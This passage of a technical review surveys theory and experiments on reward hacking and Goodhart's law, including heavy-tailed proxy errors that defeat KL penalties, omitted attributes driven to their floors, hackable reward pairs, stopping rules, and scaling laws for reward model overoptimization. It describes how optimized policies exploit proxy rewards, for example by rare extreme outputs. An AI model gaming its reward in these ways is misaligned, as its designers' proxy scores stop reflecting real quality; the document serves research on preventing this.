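True scores can have thick tails too. If the true score and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the true score's tail is thicker, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, because an extreme proxy score then usually belongs to an exceptionally good option. If the discrepancy's tail is thicker, the correlation eventually turns negative, but sometimes only under very strong selection. In one of the paper's examples, it turned negative at a selection rate of about one option in four million, whereas a designer following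 the rule of thumb would have stopped at one in 256. A designer who knows only the correlation therefore can't tell how much selection is safe.

### When bad options have larger errors

All of these results assume that the error is independent of the true score. Dropping the assumption makes little difference if the two are jointly normal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's notation, *a* is the variance of the true score, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. Under strong selection, raising the threshold by one point adds (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points of true score. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, this is 0.8 when *c* = 0, about 0.73 when *c* = 0.2 and about 0.94 when *c* = −0.2. The slope stays positive as long as the true scores vary more than the errors. If the errors varied more and had a strong negative correlation with the true score, the slope could be negative,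 but then the proxy would be negatively correlated with the true score even before selection, and a designer would probably notice.

Their second case combines an exponential true score with power-law errors and makes large errors most likely when the true score is small. The average true score of options above a threshold *m* then shrinks like (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), where η is the smallest possible error and *b* is now the exponent of the power law. This case is also strong in their sense, because the average tends to zero, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that, contrary to what one would expect, the average falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. That result depends on measuring pressure by the threshold. The share of options above *m* is also about (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), so keeping the top 1% leaves an average true score of about 0.01 whatever the exponent, compared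 with 1 without selection.

Dependence between the error and the true score can do unlimited damage when true scores have no lower bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of true score, so a designer who checked the proxy for bias and unequal noise would find neither. But the errors have thicker tails for worse options. The most extreme errors therefore come from the worst options, and as selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average true score of the selected options goes to minus infinity.

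Selecting by a proxy can fail even when its errors are normal rather than heavy-tailed. If the errors vary most for the worst options, the highest proxy scores eventually come from those options, because a normal error with standard deviation 2 exceeds 6 more than a million times as often as one with standard deviation 1. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* can then end up worse than choosing at random. In their simulations this happened by *n* = 512, and one of the proxies that failed ordered ordinary options fairly well, with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

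### Why a KL penalty may not help

Engineers count on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the proxy is still reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail to do this when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the original but occasionally produces an output with an enormous proxy score. Suppose the starting policy scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. The new policy does so with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves the same, which raises the average proxy score by at least about 10 points. With *t* = 1,000, the new policy produces these outputs 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15. With *t* = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000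 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average still rises by at least about 10 points, but the KL penalty is almost zero. If the starting policy's probability of scoring above *t* were e^(−*t*) instead, the divergences at these two values of *t* would be about 9.9 and 10.

The original policy still determines nearly all the outputs, so the average true score hardly changes, provided the distribution of true scores has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, in which the proxy score is very high but the average true score is no better than the original policy's. They show that the same construction works for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

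They also prove that if the true score and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true score is unbounded, then relaxing the KL penalty lets the average true score grow without limit. Similar results hold when the designer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, so the danger isn't specific to KL divergence.

The theorem proves only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist; training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, a method engineers sometimes use. The policy can then raise its proxy score by making rare exploits more extreme, which reduces quality everywhere else.

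Penalizing Rényi divergence of order 2 can close this loophole, because it penalizes making very rare outputs common much more heavily than KL divergence does. It is the logarithm of the sum, over all outputs *z*, of π(*z*)²/π₀(*z*). In the example, the two policies would have divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme exploit now receives the larger penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rényi penalties limit how far the proxy score can rise for a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails, though not power laws. A limit on the proxy score does not guarantee that the true score improves. In tests across five environments, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that a closely related penalty, chi-squared divergence, often prevented reward hacking better than KL divergence.

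Engineers can also cap the reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new misspecification. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Gui and colleagues note that best-of-*n* depends only on the order of the scores, so compressing the reward scale doesn't change which output it selects, even when that output's score is inflated.

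### What designers can observe of the tail

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

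Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas the theorem describes a large gain in reward for little KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a better one may exist.

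These tests measured the tail of the proxy, but the theorems concern the tail of its errors. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed proxy is good evidence of light-tailed errors, but they doubt that the errors are independent of the true score. They suggest that this dependence explains why true scores have fallen in experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails. In their example, true scores are normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for options with true scores between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with variance 4. The errors average zero at every true score, yet nearly all the highest proxy scores come from these middling options. Kwa and colleagues say the average true score approaches 0 as the proxy score rises. The limit should be 1, because the middling options that reach very high proxy scores are mostly those with true scores near 1. With either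 limit the average stays bounded, whereas with independent normal errors it would grow indefinitely.

Even the proxy's tail is difficult to estimate. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it separately for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard method that uses only the most extreme values in a sample. Using very few of these values makes the estimate noisy, while using more brings in ordinary scores that provide little information about the tail. The estimate may also not help predict failure. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting *n* would improve best-of-*n*, the spread of the highest scores did no better than chance.

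They had much more success when they could check the answers. On public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, they compared the outputs in the top eighth by score with all outputs for the same prompts. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the high-scoring outputs were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. This comparison predicted very well where a limit on *n* would help, although ordinary rank accuracy did about equally well. The comparison requires labelled outcomes, which designers often lack for the qualities that led them to use a proxy.

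Labels don't show how the proxy behaves beyond the sample, either. Suppose the proxy goes wrong only among the top one in 10,000 outputs. Gui and colleagues prove a bound under which this can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 0.3 percentage points, but that of best-of-10,000 by up to 63. In one of their simulations, where the error distribution had an only slightly heavy tail, the true score was still rising at *n* = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to its average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws on this kind of theory to argue for a limit on optimization, but the theory can be used to locate that limit only if the tail is known.

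The tail may also change once the system is in use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shift what its user likes, and whose designers underestimate that effect when they test it. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores correlated with true scores at 0.8, but the algorithm with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They regard this result as suggestive, not compelling, but the discrepancy between the two scores appeared to have a heavy tail. Testing on fixed data would have missed it because the errors came from the algorithm's effect on the user.

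## Theorems on reward functions that differ from the true one

The damage from heavy-tailed errors depends on a distribution that designers can rarely observe. Researchers have also proved results that don't depend on such a distribution. These results show how optimizing a proxy can affect the true score when the proxy differs from the true objective in a stated way.

### Leaving out something that matters

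A designer who cannot write down everything she values may reward only part of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* attributes that she values. Raising any attribute raises the true score but also uses more of a shared, limited resource, such as money or attention. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each of them. From its starting state, the system moves through other possible states to maximize the proxy score.

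Such a system lowers the attributes that the proxy omits, and it can settle only when all of them are at their minimums. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute and get a higher proxy score. The outcome might still be acceptable if the minimums are high.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every *u*, the set of possible states with a true score of at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Then for any *u*, however low, complete optimization of the proxy brings the true score down to *u* or below.

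To see why, take all the possible states with a true score of at least *u*. Because the set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy score. Starting there, the system can still lower the omitted attribute, because its floor is low enough, and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one. The new proxy score is higher than that of any state in the set, so a system that optimizes completely must end up outside it, with a true score below *u*. The argument holds however the system searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the first condition is necessary, by constructing harmless cases whenever it fails.

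Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true score gained per extra unit of resource used to raise it. Suppose that the true score and the resource use are both sums over attributes, and that the resource needed to raise any attribute by one more unit never approaches zero. Then the condition holds if each sensitivity falls steadily to zero as its attribute grows.

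An invented example shows how much the floor matters. A website divides a resource between revenue *x* and its users' well-being *y*, with *x* + *y* at most 4. The true score is 2 − e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), and the proxy is *x* alone. Zero is an arbitrary point on each scale, and negative values are worse than it.

| Revenue *x* (the proxy score) | Well-being *y* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
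| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 8 | −4 | −52.60 |

If well-being cannot fall below 0, complete optimization only returns the site to its original true score. With a floor of −4, the result is disastrous. If the true score were *x* + *y*, trading one for the other would never do harm, and the first condition would fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true score is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward a proxy score that counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises the proxy score, the true score rises at first and then falls. The proxy score is highest when the two rewarded attributes are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, which gives a true score of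 14.1. A site that started at 1, 1, 7 and 7 would have dropped from 16. The loss stops there because pushing an attribute below zero would add to the sum of squares and leave less room for the rewarded attributes.

The theorem covers only proxies that ignore an attribute entirely. A proxy can also fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct except that it also gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward *M* but commits the system to a long wait elsewhere. If the wait lasts a hundred steps, going for the real goal yields about *M*/100 per step. If the proxy gives *M*/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, staying there yields more, so the system never moves on.

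### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can prevent the loss. One is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes. The designer defines the proxy as the true score with those attributes fixed at their starting values, so the two scores are equal in every state the system may reach. The rule is hard to apply in practice because the system has to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. It can also block all progress. In the website example, the whole resource is already in use at the start, so a system that had to keep *y* at 4 could not raise *x* at all.

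The other change lets the designer inspect the state at regular intervals and then replace the proxy or switch the system off. Inspection alone is not enough for a guarantee, because a system could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny proxy gain before the first check. In that worst case, the designer's best choice is to switch it off immediately. The proof therefore assumes an efficient system, which takes resources from omitted attributes only to spend them on rewarded ones.

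With an efficient system, the designer should reward the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Close to the current state, moving a unit of resource to them adds more to the true score than it takes away. She then has to update the proxy before the system moves too far. In the website example, an extra unit of resource initially adds about 1 point if spent on revenue and 0.02 if spent on well-being, so she rewards revenue. She stops at *x* = *y* = 2, where the sensitivities are equal and the true score is as high as possible.

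With more attributes, this procedure can stall before it reaches the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two changes avoids this problem. At each update, the designer rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest constant. These guarantees assume that returns never increase and that the system does not interfere with the designer's updates. They also assume that the designer can tell which attributes matter most at the moment and knows exactly how the rewarded attributes contribute to the true score. The results are a reason to revise objectives regularly, but their assumptions leave out much of the difficulty of specifying an objective.

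### When two reward functions are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make no assumption about resources or diminishing returns. They consider whether any improvement in the proxy score could lower the true score. Write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

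*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two reward functions may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. Any increase in the proxy score is at least 1 point, and ignoring the kitchen can hide a loss of at most 1 point, so a higher proxy score never means a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together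 are worth twice as much.

Ignoring differences in value can be equally risky. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1.

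### Why almost every pair disagrees somewhere

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its score is the sum of reward times visit count over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a linear function on that space, so the score rises fastest in one fixed direction.

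Let *u* and *v* be the directions, each of length 1, in which the two scores rise fastest among the visit counts that policies can produce. Let θ be the angle between them. Start from a policy with room to move in every direction and take a small step along *u* − *v*. The two scores change in proportion to

*u* · (*u* − *v*) = 1 − cos θ and *v* · (*u* − *v*) = cos θ − 1.

If either reward function has no direction of increase, it is trivial. Otherwise, the two are equivalent when θ is zero. When θ is not zero, the first score rises and the second falls, so the pair is hackable.

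The argument applies to any set of policies that contains a small region where a policy can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the region. The policies that give every action some positive probability form such a region. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not avoid the result, because each of these sets also contains such a region.

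*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves this theorem in a different way and extends it to a second kind of error, in which the designer has the right reward function but trains the policy in a simulator that gets the environment's dynamics slightly wrong. The score is not linear in the dynamics, so the proof compares how a policy's scores in the simulator and the real environment change as the policy changes. If the two scores move in opposite directions anywhere, a small change to the policy there produces a pair of policies that they rank differently. If they always rise together throughout a small region, they must rank all policies identically. An imperfect simulator therefore also ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it is equivalent or trivial.

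A finite set of policies is an exception, because there may be no policy close enough to reveal the disagreement. Suppose a designer gradually rotates the true reward function towards its opposite. Before any two policies swap places in the ranking, they must tie. At the first tie, the rotated reward function is no longer equivalent to the original but does not yet reverse any ranking, so the two reward functions form an unhackable pair. The exception covers the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

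*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the first tie makes all the policies tie. The simplest case where the condition fails is a set of two policies, which any proxy either ranks correctly, reverses or does not distinguish.

The exception guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but finding it by this method requires knowing the true reward function. The exception also no longer holds if the policy explores at random with even a small probability that can vary from state to state. The general theorem, however, does not automatically apply to large neural networks. A language model can receive far more distinct texts than it has parameters, so it cannot make every small change to its behaviour independently. Skalse and colleagues show that if an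 infinite set of policies does not allow such independent changes, an unhackable proxy may or may not exist.

A designer can also settle for a guarantee about very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its learned reward function is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the one that is optimal for the learned reward and a reference policy. This rules out the case where training appears to improve on the reference policy but produces a worse one, though other policies might still have been better.

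### What hackability leaves open

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two disagree about which of two policies is better, even if training would never find the policy with the higher true score. Hackability is therefore, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that achievement.

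*Correlated Proxies* objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is too restrictive because almost no proxy can meet its standard. It argues that a useful definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should specify how low the true score has to fall. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", but they also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the weaker conclusion that the ranking of policies alone cannot guarantee safety.

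Hackability also does not depend on how large a disagreement is. Suppose the proxy reward is within *c* of the true reward for every state and action, and the visit counts add up to *h*, the effective planning horizon. Each policy's proxy score is then within *ch* of its true score, so the proxy can rank a worse policy higher only if the true scores differ by at most 2*ch*. With rewards between 0 and 1, *c* = 0.01 and *h* = 100, choosing the policy with the highest proxy score loses at most 2 points of true score out of 100, even though the pair is still hackable.

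Errors in the dynamics can do much more harm because they build up over time. The bound in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that if the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01, no two policies can differ by more than 1 point in opposite directions in the simulator and the true environment over an effective horizon of 11 steps. Over 100 steps, the bound rises to almost 50 points, and the paper constructs a case that reaches it.

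### Why the path of training turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of visit counts to explain how training can improve the true score and then reduce it. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. On each face, the policy never takes a particular action in a particular state, and it cannot move past the face because visit counts cannot be negative.

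One way to measure the difference between a proxy reward function and the true one is the angle between them, after removing any part of the reward that no choice of policy can affect. An angle of zero means they are equivalent. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest. It first follows a straight line, and the true score rises. When it reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest. The true score may fall in this new direction.

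A two-dimensional polytope is enough to show when this happens. Let the proxy and true reward vectors have length 1 and an angle θ between them, and let φ be the angle between the proxy vector and a line pointing straight out of the face. Sliding along the face raises the proxy score by sin φ per unit of distance. The true score changes by sin(φ − θ) if the true reward is rotated from the proxy away from the direction of sliding, and by sin(φ + θ) if it is rotated towards it. With θ = 30°, the rates are as follows.

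| Position | Proxy score | True score, leaning away | True score, leaning towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the polytope | +1.00 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| On a face with φ = 40° | +0.64 | +0.17 | +0.94 |
| On a face with φ = 20° | +0.34 | −0.17 | +0.77 |

The true score falls only if θ is larger than φ and the true reward is tilted away from the direction of ascent. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Later faces therefore tend to have a smaller φ, so the risk of a fall grows with optimization pressure. A smaller angle between the reward functions reduces this risk.

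The final policy can also change abruptly as the angle between the proxy and the true reward grows. In an example from Karwowski and colleagues with two states and two actions, training ends at a different corner of the polytope once the angle passes a critical value, and the true score rises and then falls during training.

This explanation of the turning point doesn't require rare, inflated outputs or random errors, but it assumes that training roughly follows steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to do so because these algorithms resemble gradient methods, though the researchers do not prove it.

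### How often the true score falls

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common the effect is by running simulations in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each run they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and built ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They trained policies on each proxy at increasing levels of optimization pressure, using two methods that make the policy gradually less random.

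The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true score ended below an earlier peak. The data points are not independent, because each run tests ten proxies built from the same two reward functions. The 19.3% includes any drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones.

Further simulations varied one property of the environment at a time. Drops were larger when the proxy was at a wider angle from the true reward (correlation 0.29), and the turning point came earlier. Drops were also slightly larger when the policy gave more weight to distant rewards. The number of states had no significant effect. Karwowski and colleagues describe the effect of the number of actions as surprisingly significant, but its correlation with drop size was only −0.06, so it explained almost none of the variation.

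These simulations show that a hackable proxy need not cause harm. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, every non-trivial proxy at any angle from the true reward was hackable, yet fewer than one in five experiments showed a drop in true reward. The unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem could not occur here, because scores in these environments have a finite range. Their theorem establishes how bad the outcome can be when the trade-offs are unfavourable and optimization is complete, but not how often real tasks have such trade-offs.

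The 19.3% frequency applies only to this mix of environments and random rewards, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems. Designers do not choose proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one. A carefully chosen proxy might do better, while a system with many more ways to act might find worse exploits.

### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step from one policy to the next could lower the true score, for some true reward within that angle, exactly when

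(gain in proxy score) / (distance between the visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

The length is again measured after removing the part of the reward that no policy can affect. Training should stop just before the first step that satisfies this inequality. The inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in the formal result. In the two-dimensional example, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5, so training continues along the face where the proxy gain is 0.64 and stops at the face where it is 0.34.

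If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, this stopping point also has the best worst-case true score. If it sometimes increases, the rule still prevents a drop in the true score but may stop at a worse point than necessary.

In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early often lost a large share of the true reward. The next table gives the percentage lost, with ranges where the two training methods differed. Numerical problems left 320 data points without this figure.

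| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The two-dimensional example shows how stopping early can lose reward. At the second face, the rule stops training because the true score might fall by 0.17 per unit of distance. But if the true reward differs from the proxy in the other direction, continuing would raise the score by 0.77 per unit. The rule stops in both cases because the proxy and the angle are the same. Most of the simulated runs had no drop to prevent, so stopping often gave up gains in the true score. In some runs it did raise the final true score, and the loss was generally smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a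 drop is essential.

The stopping rule would also be difficult to use on a large system. The designer would have to estimate visit counts by running the policy many times, which can be slow and imprecise. She would also need a reliable upper limit on the angle. A limit that is too high stops training earlier than necessary, while with one that is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy may do as badly as one trained without any stopping rule. Expert judgements of the true score could help her estimate the angle.

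Karwowski and colleagues also propose improving the proxy each time training reaches the stopping point. An expensive but accurate evaluator supplies a better proxy and a tighter limit on the angle, and training then resumes. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true objective, assuming the evaluator's corrections eventually bring the angle down to zero. Someone must therefore be able to specify the true ranking of policies more and more exactly.

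## Experiments on learned reward models

Karwowski and colleagues wrote the true reward for their simulations, so they could calculate the true score at any point in training. Nobody can calculate the true quality of a language model's answers, so researchers have mostly treated the score of one large reward model as the true score. They train smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then record how the large model's score changes as they optimize answers for a small model's score.

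### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra output, a number *r* that scores an answer to a prompt. Engineers train it on pairs of answers that a judge has compared, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

A lead of 1 point means A should win 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. For each pair, training reduces −ln P, where P is the model's probability for the answer the judge chose. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, which is no better than guessing. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt.

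Engineers then optimize a policy against the score, using best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning. The policy's answers gradually become less like those the judges compared, but the reward model still scores them.

### A large model in place of people

Finding the turning point directly would require new human judgements at every level of optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment in this area, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each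 proxy and tracked the gold score, shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, they calculated the divergence as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000. In both methods the gold score rose and then fell, and a simple curve with two positive coefficients, *a* and *b*, fitted it well:

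- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·ln *d*)

The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, which is zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, which is zero when ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. Substituting these distances into the curves gives the peak scores.

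| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point (*d*) | *a*/(2*b*) | exp(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Peak gold score | *a*²/(4*b*) | *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Gold score back to zero (*d*) | *a*/*b* | exp(*a*/*b*) |

With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. (One caption in the paper labels *a*/(2*b*) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

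Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several against the data, not by deriving them from a theory. They settled on the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new scores well. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it is probably wrong for small *d*, but a version without this flaw extrapolated much worse.

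They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, a smaller *b* means that the reward model stays more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

### What moves the turning point

For both methods, *b* fell smoothly as the number of parameters in the proxy increased. In reinforcement learning, *a* barely changed, so the same value could be used for every size. The turning point in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on 1/*b*, so a modest reduction in *b* can move it a long way. With *a* = 1, reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the turning point from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

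More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data changes *a* and *b*.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

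At any given distance from the starting policy, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but the same gold score. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that a penalty can be of limited use even without the heavy-tailed errors that can make it fail in theory.

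They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same optimization pressure in both methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Another way to delay the fall is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the proxy. Suppose a team does this in *k* rounds, each covering a distance of *d*/*k*, and that *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up. The final gold score is then

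*k* × (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) + *bd* ln *k*.

The benefit of the extra rounds is *bd* ln *k*, so the second round adds 0.69*bd* and the fourth only 0.29*bd*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later ran such rounds with a gold model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimization.

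### How much data a given amount of selection needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule relating the amount of comparison data to the possible gain in gold score. They treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *N* draws is on average about σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean when *N* is large. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers, and only a fraction *p* of these are relevant to a given prompt. No method of training the proxy on the comparisons can therefore gain more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). A policy with KL divergence *K* from the starting policy also can't gain more than σ√(2*K*). The lower of the two limits applies, so increasing *K* much beyond ln(*pM*) doesn't guarantee further improvement and risks overoptimization.

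They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, training the proxies on *M* comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts they drew 8,192 answers, applied best-of-*n* for many values of *n*, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. The peak therefore rises very slowly with more data. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(ln *M*) only from 2.53 to 3.55.

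The exact formula is less certain than the slowness of the trend. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* explained 99.0% of the variation, a fit statistically indistinguishable from that of √(ln *M*), but √(ln *M*) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues increased *M* by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their curve combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

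Best-of-*n* may also be safe for many tasks at ordinary values of *n*, because Gui and colleagues rarely found high-scoring outputs to be worse than average.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

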